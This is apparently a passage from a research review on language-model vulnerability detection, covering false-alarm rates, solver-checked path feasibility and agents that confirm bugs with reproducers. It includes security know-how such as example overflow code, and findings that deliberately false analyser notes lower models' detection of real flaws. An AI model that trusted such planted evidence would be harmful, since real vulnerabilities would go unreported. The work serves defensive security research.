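Many of the models answered "unsafe" even when the flawed code lay on a path that the program could not take. CodeLlama, CodeQwen and Gemma called nearly all the code unsafe, including the original safe functions. Llama 3.1 405B correctly labelled 87% of the unsafe functions but only 24% of the safe ones.

*SV-TrustEval-C* limited each answer to 50 tokens, enough to name an option but not to work through the branches, and left out OpenAI's o1 because of its cost. Its results are therefore probably a poor guide to how current reasoning models perform, and better evidence of how models judge code without a chain of thought. GPT-4-turbo's score was low partly because it often chose "do not know".

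The benchmark results also showed a sign of memorisation. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 61% to 86% when it saw the safe and unsafe versions of an original Juliet function together, but on the new variants its score fell from 37% to 12% when related questions were shown together. The researchers suggest that the model had seen the original pairs side by side in its training data.

### Finding flaws in whole projects

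In a benchmark of functions, the code to examine has already been selected. A tool that searches a whole project has to find the relevant code, follow values between functions, and avoid giving developers too many false alarms. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li and colleagues compared five research tools built on language models with two conventional tools, CodeQL and Semgrep. Each of the five research tools either combines a model with some form of program analysis or imitates such analysis.

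They first ran the tools on 222 known vulnerabilities. RepoAudit found 27 of the 64 flaws in C and C++ code, although the researchers had told it the exact sources and sinks. They attributed 13 of its 37 misses to misread control flow, often in code with nested branches or jumps. KNighter, the other model-based tool for these languages, found none, and neither did CodeQL or Semgrep. For Java, INFERROI found 31 of 50 resource leaks (where a program fails to release something it has opened), and CodeQL found 5.

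The conventional tools missed the C and C++ flaws mainly because their rules did not cover the functions each project uses. In one example from the Linux kernel, a function allocates memory with `dev_alloc_skb` and then returns early without releasing it. CodeQL's standard rules look for common allocation functions such as `malloc`, so they do not track memory allocated with `dev_alloc_skb`.

Li and colleagues then ran the tools on 24 current projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, the text editor vim and the Jenkins build server. Two of the researchers checked up to ten reports from each tool on each project, which took more than 150 hours. The totals below are sums of their counts for the individual projects.

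| Tool | Language model | Reports checked | False | Average time per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoAudit | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67 | 65 (97%) | 7.5 hours |
| KNighter | o3-mini | 29 | 29 (100%) | 2.4 hours |
| IRIS | GPT-4 | 107 | 101 (94%) | 3.6 hours |
| LLMDFA | GPT-4 | 15 | 14 (93%) | 33 hours |
| INFERROI | GPT-4 | 30 | 28 (93%) | 1.3 hours |
| CodeQL | none | 87 | 77 (89%) | 21 minutes |
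| Semgrep | none | 50 | 49 (98%) | 38 seconds |

Only 22 of the 385 reports were real. CodeQL had the lowest share of false reports, but the samples are too small and the projects too different to rank the tools reliably. The limit of ten reports per project also hides large differences in how many warnings the tools issue. CodeQL issued 6,345 warnings on the multimedia project gpac alone, and 4,827 of them were about missing null checks on functions that never return a null pointer under the project's conventions. RepoAudit avoided those warnings because its model could interpret the surrounding code.

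The model-based tools also cost much more to run. RepoAudit used an average of 45 million input tokens per project, with a maximum of 225 million.

RepoAudit's 97% false-alarm rate is far higher than the 22% in the paper that introduced it. The two studies used different projects, and Li and colleagues ran the tool with its default list of sources and sinks. All 30 memory-leak reports they checked were false, compared with 21 of 23 null-pointer reports. A tool's false-alarm rate evidently depends a lot on the project, the settings and the type of flaw, so applying one study's rate to another codebase is risky.

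### What caused the false reports

The most common cause was shallow reasoning across functions, which accounted for 136 of the 363 false reports. RepoAudit, for instance, follows only three layers of function calls by default, because each extra layer greatly increases the cost. If a caller beyond that limit has already checked a value, the tool misses the check and reports the value as dangerous.

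Another 69 false reports came from misidentified sources and sinks. In one case, RepoAudit's model was analysing a Linux sound driver written in C that has a variable called `new`, which in C++ is a keyword that allocates memory. The model treated the variable as a pointer that might be null and reported a crash, but the variable held a small number that the function had just assigned. IRIS treated Java's `Map.put`, which stores a value in a table, as a dangerous operation, so it could follow the data correctly and still raise a false alarm.

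Another 46 reports did not account for an important statement on the path, such as a check or an early return. The tools built on language models also sometimes reported issues that did not fit the definition of the flaw in their instructions, though the paths they described may well be real.

### Claude Code and Codex on web applications

Unlike the research tools, which restrict the model to a fixed procedure, general coding agents can choose which files to read as they search a project. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) describes a trial of two such agents on 11 large open-source Python web applications. The company's security researchers reviewed the more than 400 findings by hand.

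Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, found 46 real vulnerabilities, and 14% of its findings were real. Codex, running o4-mini, found 21, and 18% of its findings were real. Semgrep calls these percentages true positive rates, but they are precision as defined here. Semgrep sells the scanner that did poorly in Li and colleagues' comparison, so it has a commercial interest in how AI agents perform.

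The agents did surprisingly well at finding flaws that let a user open someone else's records by changing an identifier in a request. To find one, an agent has to notice that a permission check is missing, which depends more on understanding the code's purpose than on working out a complicated path condition.

The results also varied between runs. A Semgrep newsletter on DEV Community reports that an agent given the same prompt on the same application produced 3, then 6, then 11 different findings. A single scan is therefore a poor measure of what an agent can find, and a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code is safe.

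### How many false alarms are hallucinated paths

Semgrep's percentages do not separate hallucinated paths from other mistakes, but some of the other studies allow a rough estimate. The figures for Claude Code and CodeQL come from a later version of Li and colleagues' study, described in the first section.

| Tool or model | False alarms due to wrong paths | Source | Who assigned the causes |
|---|---|---|---|
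| RepoAudit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | Li and colleagues | Two researchers |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | Later version of the same study | Mostly an AI agent |
| CodeQL | 36% | Later version of the same study | Mostly an AI agent |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, fine-tuned to reason | 32% | Huang and colleagues | A language model |

The rows are not a ranking because their definitions differ. For RepoAudit, the category covers cases where the tool analysed a nonexistent path because it overlooked a branch or misunderstood how data moves. For the fine-tuned model, it covers any misreading of the order of execution or of whether a line can run. The 32% is also an example from one model and one setting.

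Even so, the table suggests that wrong paths cause a substantial minority of false alarms. The real share is probably higher under this report's definition, because several other categories also contain hallucinated paths. For example, the false alarm about the variable `new` is classed as a misidentified source, but the reported crash depended on a null value that could not occur. Many of the reports attributed to shallow reasoning must also describe infeasible paths, since a check that the tool missed would have stopped the program from reaching the reported line. A false alarm about `Map.put` does not involve a hallucinated path, because the program can take the reported path.

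Misread paths seem to lead to false alarms much more often than to missed flaws. In the same setting, they accounted for 32.0% of the fine-tuned model's false alarms but 6.1% of the flaws it missed. Mistaken beliefs about library functions accounted for 17.7% of false alarms and 5.2% of missed flaws. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the most common causes of missed flaws were misapplied definitions and poor understanding of code that runs in parallel.

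### How far these figures apply to newer models

The exact rates should not be applied to the models of December 2026, because the project-scale tools used GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, and TrapEval used small open models. Bayer and colleagues found that newer models rarely invent a path to an error on short programs.

Vulnerabilities in whole projects still seem to be difficult to find. *VulnGym* (2026), a benchmark that Tencent released in August, tests agents on real vulnerabilities in complete code repositories. It covers seven models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, inside agents such as Claude Code. The agents were largely unable to find the vulnerabilities on their own, although similar agents are good at fixing reported bugs and reorganising large codebases. Many of the flaws are missing or faulty permission checks, so agents often fail because they misunderstand what the application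 should allow, not because they misjudge which path it takes.

GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* reports better results from an agent that works through a prepared series of auditing tasks. GitHub says the agent is very effective at finding ways around login and permission checks, though it is describing its own tool. This does not necessarily conflict with VulnGym's result, because an agent with expert instructions on what to look for has an easier job than one without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro likewise did far better once the prompt named the type of flaw.

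There is less evidence on whether false alarms have become rarer. Nobody appears to have repeated the January study's manual review with the strongest models released since the summer. Confirmation rates from projects such as curl, which receive AI-written reports from many tools, measure more directly the accuracy of the reports that reach developers.

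## Trials that check the model's paths with static analysis and constraint solvers

Language models often misjudge whether a path is possible, so several research systems let the model propose a path and use other software to check it. Some pass the branch conditions to a constraint solver. Others give the model evidence from a static analyser but let the model decide. A solver is good at detecting contradictory conditions, but it checks only the formula it receives, and in a 2024 trial 11% to 24% of the formulas a model wrote were wrong. In the clearest comparison so far, from June 2026, GPT-5.5 removed more false alarms when it made the final decision than when an analyser made it, but it also dismissed more than a quarter of the real bugs.

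### From a path to a solver query

The solver-based systems follow roughly the same steps. The model reads the code and proposes a path from a source to a sink. A parser, which is ordinary software that breaks code into its grammatical parts, lists each branch on that path and which side the path takes. The model then translates the branch conditions into a short script for an SMT solver, usually Z3. If the solver finds that the conditions cannot all be true at once, the system drops the report.

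The false crash report on `buf` needs line 2 to be false and line 4 to be true:

```python
from z3 import *

n = Int("n")
fast = Bool("fast")        # stands for: mode == "fast"

s = Solver()
s.add(Not(n > 0))          # line 2 is false, so buf stays None
s.add(And(fast, n > 0))    # line 4 is true, so line 5 reads buf
print(s.check())
```

The script prints `unsat`, short for "unsatisfiable", and the system discards the report. If `first_byte` lacked the guard `and n > 0`, the second constraint would be only `fast`. Z3 would then return `sat` and could supply values such as n = 0 and fast = true, which a developer could try in a real run.

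### LLMDFA: a script for every path

*LLMDFA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents an early system of this kind, which looks for bugs by tracing data from sources to sinks. The model first writes small parsing scripts to find the sources and sinks, and the system tests these on example programs until they make no mistakes. The model then analyses one function at a time to determine which values can reach which others, and the system joins these summaries into paths across functions. Finally, a parser collects the branch conditions on each path, and the model writes a Z3 script for them. If the script crashes, the model is given the error message and up to three attempts to repair it. If these fail, LLMDFA falls back on the model's own judgement.

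In one example, a Java function divides by `b` only if `Math.abs(b) > 1`. GPT-3.5 on its own reported a division by zero there. LLMDFA's script contains the constraints `b == 0` and `Abs(b) > 1`, which Z3 finds unsatisfiable.

On the Java programs in the Juliet collection, LLMDFA with GPT-3.5 detected division by zero with 74% precision and 92% recall. Pinpoint, a conventional analyser, had 94% precision but found only 63% of the bugs. When LLMDFA searched real Android malware for leaks of private data and similar flows, its precision was 75% and its recall 61%. Most of its errors on the malware came from the stage that summarises data flow, which the solver does not check.

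After three repairs, only 0.6% to 4.9% of the Z3 scripts still failed to run, depending on the type of bug. But only 76% to 89% encoded the path condition correctly. One recurring mistake was to translate `Math.abs(b) > 1` as "b > 1 and b < −1", when it should be "or". No number satisfies the wrong version, so Z3 rejects every path that contains it. This happens to be the right result when checking whether b can be zero, because zero fails the correct condition too, but the same mistake would hide a bug that needed a large b.

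Wang and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. They removed the script and asked the model directly whether each path was feasible, which isolates the effect of the solver. Only the division-by-zero programs could show this effect, because the programs for the other two types of bug contained no infeasible paths that could cause a false report. The solver made no significant difference on those other programs. Even with the solver, about 18% of the division-by-zero paths that LLMDFA accepted with GPT-3.5 were infeasible.

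### LLM4PFA: one function at a time

*Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents LLM4PFA, a system that filters warnings from conventional analysers. It follows the chain of function calls from source to sink. In each function, it collects the conditions that must be true to reach the next step and those that must be false because they would trigger an early exit such as `return`. An AI agent then works out which values each variable can have at that point. The system adds each result to the Z3 script immediately and stops as soon as the constraints become unsatisfiable.

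Path conditions often depend on code in other functions. In one false alarm from the Linux kernel, CodeQL warned that a null pointer could pass through the function `consume_skb` and cause a crash later. But `consume_skb` first calls `skb_unref`, which returns false for a null pointer, and that makes `consume_skb` return early. Without the code of `skb_unref`, a solver could not rule out the path. LLM4PFA's agent can fetch the code of such functions, and of the functions they call, for up to five rounds.

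Du and colleagues tested LLM4PFA on 364 warnings about the Linux kernel, the encryption library OpenSSL and the multimedia library Libav. The warnings came from the analysers CodeQL, Infer and Cppcheck, and 45 were real bugs. The table compares LLM4PFA with LLMDFA and with LLM4SA, which simply asks the model about each warning. All three used GPT-4o-mini.

| | LLM4PFA | LLM4SA | LLMDFA |
|---|---|---|---|
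| False null-pointer warnings removed | 72% | 51% | 35% |
| False buffer-overflow warnings removed | 86% | 26% | 2% |
| False use-after-free warnings removed | 96% | 92% | 32% |
| Real bugs kept | 93% | 90% | 67% |

LLM4PFA filtered out 3 of the 45 real bugs, all of which were null-pointer bugs. The 67 warnings of the other two types were all false, so a tool that dismissed every one of them would have scored 100%, and we can't tell from the high percentages there whether LLM4PFA would filter out a real overflow. Among the null-pointer warnings, about 15% were real before filtering and 36% of those left were real afterwards.

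LLMDFA also uses Z3, yet it did worse than asking the model directly. Du and colleagues adapted its prompts for C, so the result may understate what LLMDFA can do, but using a solver is evidently not enough by itself.

Their ablations don't show how much the solver contributes, because every version kept it. On CodeQL's null-pointer warnings, the full system removed 71% of the false alarms. This fell to 26% when the agent could not fetch other functions, and to 30% when the model had to translate all the constraints into one script. Many of those scripts failed, and a failed script leaves the warning in place. In one case, the full system dismissed a warning about a real bug because it had extracted a condition wrongly. The single-script version kept that warning only because its script failed.

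### BugLens: guided judgement without a solver

BugLens (2025) leaves the whole judgement to the model but makes it follow the steps of a program analysis. *Towards More Accurate Static Analysis for Taint-Style Bug Detection in Linux Kernel*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, applied it to 251 warnings from Suture, a research analyser that follows untrusted user input through kernel drivers. Only 24 of the warnings were real bugs, a false positive rate of 90%.

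The model first assumes that an attacker can give the suspicious variable any value, ignores all checks in the code, and decides whether any harm could follow. This removes harmless cases, such as timer arithmetic that the kernel's developers expect to overflow. For the remaining warnings, the model works out the conditions for reaching the dangerous operation, looks for checks on the variable, and lists what each check does on each path. In one example, the function `check_x` keeps x between 0 and 100 if a setting equals 1, but does not restrict x for some other values of that setting. A model that relied on the function's name would wrongly treat x as safe.

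BugLens with OpenAI's o3-mini reduced the false alarms from 227 to 9 and kept all 24 real bugs, which raised precision from 10% to 72%. Suture's developers had dismissed four of those bugs after checking the warnings by hand. Individual runs of BugLens missed some bugs, but running the model several times and taking the majority answer corrected those misses.

Li and colleagues also tested simpler versions on 120 of the warnings, 22 of which were real bugs. "Guidance" in the table means detailed instructions and worked examples for analysing conditions. Each cell gives the number of real bugs missed, then the number of false alarms kept.

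| Model | Plain question | Steps without guidance | Steps with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 18 / 7 | 10 / 1 | 0 / 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 / 23 | 7 / 7 | 1 / 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5 / 42 | 10 / 6 | 4 / 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 / 24 | 14 / 4 | 12 / 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 / 51 | 17 / 2 | 13 / 2 |

This ablation isolates the effect of the guidance, which clearly helped. But the steps alone made most of the models dismiss far too many warnings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed one real bug when asked a plain question and 17 when told to look for checks, probably because it found a check and did not verify that it worked. Even with guidance, Claude and Gemini dismissed more than half of the real bugs. Li and colleagues wrote the guidance in response to mistakes they had seen, apparently on these same warnings, so o3-mini's perfect record may not carry over to other code. They did not test a version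 with a solver, but suggest symbolic verification of the model's reasoning as future work.

### ZeroFalse, and whether models question a tool's evidence

*ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) also lets the model decide whether each CodeQL warning is a real flaw. The model receives the data-flow trace from source to sink, the code along that path, and a list of 10 to 20 rules about that type of flaw. The best F1 scores were 0.912 on 1,974 warnings about small artificial Java programs (Grok 4) and 0.955 on warnings about seven real projects (GPT-5).

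These scores measure how well the model spots false alarms, not bugs. Precision is the share of dismissed warnings that were false, and recall is the share of false alarms that the model dismissed. The second dataset has only 35 false alarms and 23 real vulnerabilities. GPT-5's score means that it dismissed 32 of the false alarms and none of the vulnerabilities. That is a good result, but 29 of the 35 false alarms came from two projects. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.910 on the artificial programs but only 0.372 on the real ones, where it dismissed 8 of the 35 false alarms.

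GPT-5's F1 on the real projects was 0.621 with a simpler prompt. That prompt lacked both the trace and the rules, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the static-analysis evidence.

One of the artificial programs shows where a model has an advantage over a solver. The program puts "safe", the user's input and "moresafe" into a list, removes the first item, and then reads the item at position 1, which is now "moresafe". CodeQL warns that the user's input reaches a database query. A model only has to keep track of three items, while a solver would first need a description of how Java lists work.

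False evidence can make a model miss real flaws. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked eleven model configurations to audit vulnerable and patched C and C++ functions, and added notes from an analyser, some of them deliberately false. True notes raised accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. A false note that a missing check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 points. A false note that an existing check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the model tended to look for the check and find it.

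This asymmetry matters for systems that pass a tool's findings to a model, because the model will probably miss the error if the tool wrongly reports that a path is safe. Telling the model in the prompt to treat the notes as unproven did not reliably help. Having the model check each note in a separate call, then showing it which notes had failed, was more promising. This recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model, but the gain for a second model was half as large and not statistically significant.

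In a preliminary experiment, Liu and Gao also checked a DeepSeek model's step-by-step reasoning about short Python programs against the programs' structure. All 337 of the model's claims about structure were correct, and its only mistakes were about values in a particular run. A tool that checked only structure would have found nothing to correct, at least in code that short.

### RepoAudit's case against solvers

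Guo and colleagues deliberately left solvers out of RepoAudit. They argue that turning a path into a formula takes a lot of work and often fails, because of the translation problems from the first section, such as loops and unbounded strings. Human reviewers instead skip irrelevant code and look for conflicting conditions, and Guo and colleagues think models can do the same within a small scope. They demonstrate this on a single function, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet ignored an irrelevant `switch` statement and pointed out two conditions that conflict.

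RepoAudit has the model analyse one function at a time and follows values through at most four functions. A parser then discards any data flow that contradicts the order in which the statements run. Finally, the model rereads the complete path and looks for conditions in different functions that contradict each other.

Without these checks, RepoAudit filed the same 40 correct reports but 38 false ones instead of 11, and its precision fell from 78% to about 51%. The checks clearly help, but Guo and colleagues removed both at once, so the ablation does not show how much of the improvement came from the model's judgement of feasibility and how much from the parser. Precision was higher with newer models in the same system, at 88% for DeepSeek-R1 and 87% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

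LLMDFA also needed about 165 times as many prompts as RepoAudit, even when it analysed only the functions on the buggy paths. It needs more because it asks the model about every pair of values that might be connected, while RepoAudit follows only the values that matter for a possible bug. The extra prompts are not due to LLMDFA's use of Z3.

In the independent test described in the previous section, 65 of 67 RepoAudit reports were false, which weakens the case for relying on model judgement. A solver might not have done better, because many false reports arose when a tool had not read the function containing the relevant check, and a solver cannot use a condition it has not been given.

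### What a solver cannot catch

The solver may accept an impossible path if the formula lacks a condition, or reject a real path if the formula contains a condition that the program doesn't impose. Suppose `first_byte` has no guard, so the crash is real, but the model adds the constraint `n >= 1` to the script because callers normally ask for at least one byte. Z3 returns `unsat`, which is correct for that formula, and the system discards a real bug. Discarding a real bug is worse than raising a false alarm because people rarely look at warnings that a tool has dismissed.

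Wang and colleagues give two examples of how LLMDFA can miss real bugs. In one, a branch depends on a function that returns true or false at random. LLMDFA does not fetch the function's code, so the model may translate the condition as "false" and reject the path. In the other, a global variable starts as false, and the program sets it to true before calling the function with the bug, but LLMDFA reads only the starting value. Wang and colleagues suggest treating any hard-to-translate condition as possibly true, which would let through some false alarms but keep the real bugs.

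Number types can cause the same problem. The Android driver described earlier refuses a 64-bit count above 16, then copies it into a 32-bit variable `n` and writes past the end of an array if `n` is above 16. A natural translation uses Z3's `Int` type, which has no size limit:

```python
from z3 import *

count = Int("count")               # a whole number of any size
n = count
solve(count <= 16, n > 16)         # prints "no solution"

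count = BitVec("count", 64)        # a 64-bit number, as in the driver
n = Extract(31, 0, count)          # the copy keeps only the lower 32 bits
solve(count <= 16, n > 16)         # finds a negative count
```

The first version "proves" that the overflow is impossible, while the second finds an input that causes it. Both scripts run without errors, so a repair loop that reacts only to error messages would never correct the first one.

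### Who should make the final decision

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li et al., 2026) addresses this danger with EVIDENT, a successor to BugLens by some of the same researchers. The model writes a harness, a small C program that sets up the driver and calls the suspicious code, but it never decides whether a warning is false. The static analyser Frama-C/Eva then calculates which values each variable could have in the harness, including too many if it can't be exact. EVIDENT dismisses a warning only if Eva rules out the error, so the warning stays if the analysis fails or is inconclusive.

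The harness can contain the same mistake as a bad formula. For the Android driver, the model might limit the count to 0 through 16, the range programs normally use. Eva would then correctly find no overflow in the harness, but the driver would still have one. EVIDENT therefore requires the harness to allow every value that an input's C type permits, and checks that the harness includes the steps in the original warning's data flow. If a check fails, the model has to revise the harness. These checks look for common mistakes but do not prove that the harness preserves every dangerous path.

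On the 200 Android driver warnings mentioned earlier, EVIDENT with GPT-5.5 dismissed 102 of the 160 false alarms and none of the 40 real bugs. With each of three other models, it dismissed at least 78 false alarms and no real bugs. The systems that let GPT-5.5 make the final decision dismissed more false alarms and were 2 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate overall, but they also dismissed 11 to 18 real bugs. Li and colleagues isolated the effect of letting the analyser decide by giving the final decision within EVIDENT back to the model, which then dismissed real bugs. However, the test included only 40 real bugs, so EVIDENT's true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%.

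These results support part of each position. Guo and colleagues are right that formal tools need help with real code. EVIDENT depends on a model to shrink the problem, and it still left 36% to 51% of the false alarms for people to check. But a model's judgement seems too unreliable to be the only reason for dismissing a warning. BugLens lost no bugs with o3-mini but more than half with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a team using it on new code could not easily tell which result to expect.

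The better choice also depends on the task. RepoAudit searches for new bugs and isn't expected to find them all, so it can reject some real paths if this makes its reports more reliable. A filter starts with warnings that may already include a serious vulnerability, so it is safer to keep every warning that an analyser or solver cannot rule out. None of these trials compares a solver with a strong 2026 model on the same, correctly extracted conditions from real software, so it is still unknown how much a solver adds once the conditions are right.

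## Trials that check the model's claims by running the code

Several bug-finding agents from 2026 report a bug only once they have a reproducer, an input or script that makes the bug happen when the program runs. This removes many hallucinated paths. In one trial, two ordinary coding agents produced supposed proofs for 92 and 82 of 96 false bug reports. A system built on the same models, which first checked each report against the code and later reran its own proofs, produced them for only 14 and 4. But it also found no valid reproducer for about a third of the real bugs. A reproducer can also mislead if it uses the code in a way the real program never does.

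### What one run can prove

If we delete the guard `and n > 0` from line 4 of `first_byte`, the call `first_byte(0, "fast")` stops with an error at line 5. That single run proves that the path 1, 2 (false), 4 (true), 5 is feasible in the unguarded function.

A run that doesn't crash proves much less than one that does. Someone could try every n from 1 to 1,000 on the unguarded function, get 0 each time, and conclude that it is safe. With the guard in place, a run with n = 0 refutes the false report's claim about that input, but not the broader claim that some input crashes the function. A solver can rule out the crashing path for every whole number at once, which no series of runs could do.

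The run also has to fail in the way the report describes. The call `first_byte("0", "fast")` passes text instead of a number and raises a `TypeError` at line 2, because Python can't compare text with a number. The real bug in the unguarded version also raises a `TypeError`, but at line 5. An agent that checked only the name of the error could therefore accept the false report on the guarded function.

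### How agents look for a reproducer

For C and C++ programs, agents usually use a sanitizer to detect the failure. The most common one, AddressSanitizer, adds checks to the program during compilation and reports an error when the program uses memory it shouldn't, for example by reading past the end of an array.

*Revelio* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical search. A cheap model reads every source file and lists suspected bugs, with the location, cause and conditions for each. The system removes duplicates and ranks the rest. A stronger model then takes one suspected bug at a time and writes a script that generates an input, and the system runs the program on that input with a sanitizer on. If the sanitizer finds nothing, the model reads the output and revises the input. If the sanitizer reports an error, the system repeats the run in a fresh process and files a report only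 if the error occurs again. After a set number of failed attempts, the system moves on to the next suspected bug.

The model can revise its input more effectively if it knows how far the last run got. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) describes an agent that receives a record of the code each run covered, so it can see whether its input reached the suspected location. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a system that traces function calls after several failures. It needed 127 rounds to reproduce one bug in date-handling code, so a limit of 100 rounds would have made it drop a real bug. It made progress only after round 40, when traces showed that the program was not reaching the faulty function.

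Some systems allow for the possibility that a bug they couldn't confirm is real. The system in *FM-Agent* (2026) labels such a bug "unconfirmed" and leaves it out of its reports. According to the news site Techzine, OpenAI's Codex Security logs suspected bugs that failed its test so that developers can look for real ones among them.

### Trials of reproducer-first agents

Hou and colleagues tested whether a prompt alone could match the result of Revelio's fixed procedure. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 throughout. The number of claims in the table is calculated from their published error rates.

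| Setup | Bugs claimed | Claims that held up | Known bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 9 | 6 | 60% |
| Prompt describing both stages, suspicion and confirmation | 9 | 7 | 60% |
| Prompt also requiring a written list of suspicions | 16 | 11 | 60% |
| Revelio | 14 | 14 | 80% |

Revelio's perfect record is partly a result of how claims were scored. A claim counted as valid if its reproducer passed an independent rerun with a sanitizer, and Revelio applies the same test before it reports anything. The increase in real bugs found is more informative, but the numbers are small, and the ablation does not isolate the effect of the rerun because Revelio also forces the model to scan each file and keeps the two stages separate.

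A larger comparison used 100 projects with one known vulnerability each, and the researchers told every agent which file contained it. Revelio found 69% of these vulnerabilities, and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 found 53%. The researchers also prompted Claude Code to confirm its suspicions, but 49% of its 107 claims failed the check.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that early experiments, in which models such as GPT-4 only read the code, raised too many false alarms to be practical. Mozilla's newer system writes and runs tests, and with Claude Mythos Preview it found 271 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla credits both better models and better techniques, so comparing the two systems cannot separate their effects.

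### Testing agents on false reports

In *AnyPoC*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond when there is no bug to reproduce. They collected 96 real bug reports and 96 false ones about seven large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Each agent had to write a working reproducer or declare the task impossible, and the researchers checked every reproducer by hand.

The AnyPoC system divides the work among three agents. An analyser compares the report with the code, a generator writes and runs a reproducer, and a checker reruns it in a fresh environment without access to the generator's reasoning.

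| System | False reports "proved" | Real bugs with a valid reproducer | Real bugs with an invalid reproducer | Average cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 92 of 96 | 43 of 96 | 51 of 96 | $2.42 |
| AnyPoC, same model | 14 of 96 | 62 of 96 | 6 of 96 | $5.02 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex | 82 of 96 | 47 of 96 | 40 of 96 | $1.26 |
| AnyPoC, same model | 4 of 96 | 61 of 96 | 2 of 96 | $2.61 |

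The ordinary agents could also run code, but they still "proved" false reports. Some invalid reproducers failed for unrelated reasons, and others were separate programs that imitated the suspected code without running it.

In an earlier search, AnyPoC had already rejected half of the false reports, which favours it here. The other half came from the projects' bug trackers. AnyPoC rejected 40 of those 48 with Claude and 47 with Codex, so its advantage seems real.

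However, the analyser made 72% of the rejections by reading the code without running it, which risks wrongly rejecting a feasible path. Of the 48 real bugs from bug trackers, AnyPoC produced a valid reproducer for only 24 with Claude and 26 with Codex. A team that treated every missing reproducer as a false alarm would have discarded about half of these bugs.

### Keeping the decision outside the model

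XBOW, a company that sells AI-driven security testing, argues that a model should never decide whether its own suspicion is correct. XBOW's *Why LLMs Hallucinate Vulnerabilities* describes a test of Z-Push, an open-source server that synchronises email and calendars with phones. An AI agent noticed unusual login behaviour and suspected an SQL injection, a flaw that lets a user's input act as a database command. Software outside the model then sent controlled requests and compared the response times with those for known-safe inputs. The system reported the flaw only after the timing pattern repeated consistently. This is the company's own account of one case, and it gives no figures on how often such checks are wrong.

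This approach requires a signal that ordinary software can detect, such as a sanitizer error or a delay. AnyPoC's checker is a language model, so it makes more mistakes but can assess a wider range of bugs. For example, AnyPoC showed that one loop in Firefox's JavaScript engine took 165 milliseconds while a nearly identical loop took 5. A sanitizer would not report this slowdown, because the program used memory correctly.

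### Filling in missing code

A model often judges a function without seeing the rest of the program. Liu, Li and colleagues, in *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?*, a paper led by researchers at the National University of Singapore and Nanjing University, give this C function as an example:

```c
int f(struct S *s) {
  int *p = s->a;
  memset(s, 0, sizeof(*s));   // fills the structure with zeros
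  return p[0];
}
```

Whether the function always returns zero depends on the definition of `struct S`. If `a` is an array inside the structure, `memset` clears it and the function always returns zero. If `a` is a pointer to memory elsewhere, `memset` clears only the pointer, and `p[0]` keeps its old value.

Liu and colleagues therefore treat a bug report about a fragment as a claim that some reasonable version of the missing code makes the bug happen. Their tool, WitGen, has a coding agent write that version. The agent leaves the original fragment unchanged and adds just enough code to make a program that compiles. WitGen runs the program and uses an independent check, such as AddressSanitizer, to see whether the bug occurs. If it does, the completed program and its input form a "witness" for the claim. Otherwise the agent tries again, for up to three rounds.

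With GPT-5.4, WitGen found witnesses for 43 of 50 real vulnerabilities. It found none for the other seven, which again shows that a claimed vulnerability can be real even when the search fails.

The researchers also tested 12 AI-written bug reports that the developers of curl, a data-transfer tool, had rejected. They chose these from 49 candidates, leaving out reports that did not describe a specific bug at an identifiable place in the code. When the agent could add any code that compiled, it produced a witness for 10 of the 12 false reports. When it had to keep the missing code reasonable, it produced four. It produced none after the researchers added facts about how curl works, but this was not an independent test because they chose those facts to match the developers' assumptions.

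One report claimed that copying a string could overflow a 40-byte buffer, although the code checks the string's length first. The witness required replacing another curl function with one that returned an unterminated string and a false length. Another report concerned `storebuffer`, which writes one character and moves a pointer forward without checking for space. WitGen created a one-byte buffer and called the function twice, which caused an overflow. The curl developers had rejected the report because callers must make sure there is enough space first.

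WitGen accepted the `storebuffer` witness as reasonable, and only the developers knew enough to tell that it wasn't. But the witness narrowed a vague warning to the question of whether curl ever calls `storebuffer` without enough space, which a maintainer can answer.

### Harnesses that misuse the code

The same problem arises when the agent has the whole program but tests only part of it. Suppose the unguarded `first_byte` has just one caller:

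```python
def handle(size):
    if size < 1:
        return 0
    return first_byte(size, "fast")
```

A test that calls `first_byte(0, "fast")` directly will crash. But `handle(0)` returns before it calls `first_byte`, so the crashing path is feasible in the function alone but infeasible in the program. A test that goes through `handle` avoids this false alarm.

Fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of automatically varied inputs, and many C libraries need a harness to pass those inputs to their functions. In *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write 115 harnesses for 23 projects. Fuzzing with these harnesses produced 81 sanitizer crashes, which show that a memory error occurred. The system attributed 44 of them, more than half, to mistakes in the harness, such as calling functions in the wrong order,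 rather than to the library.

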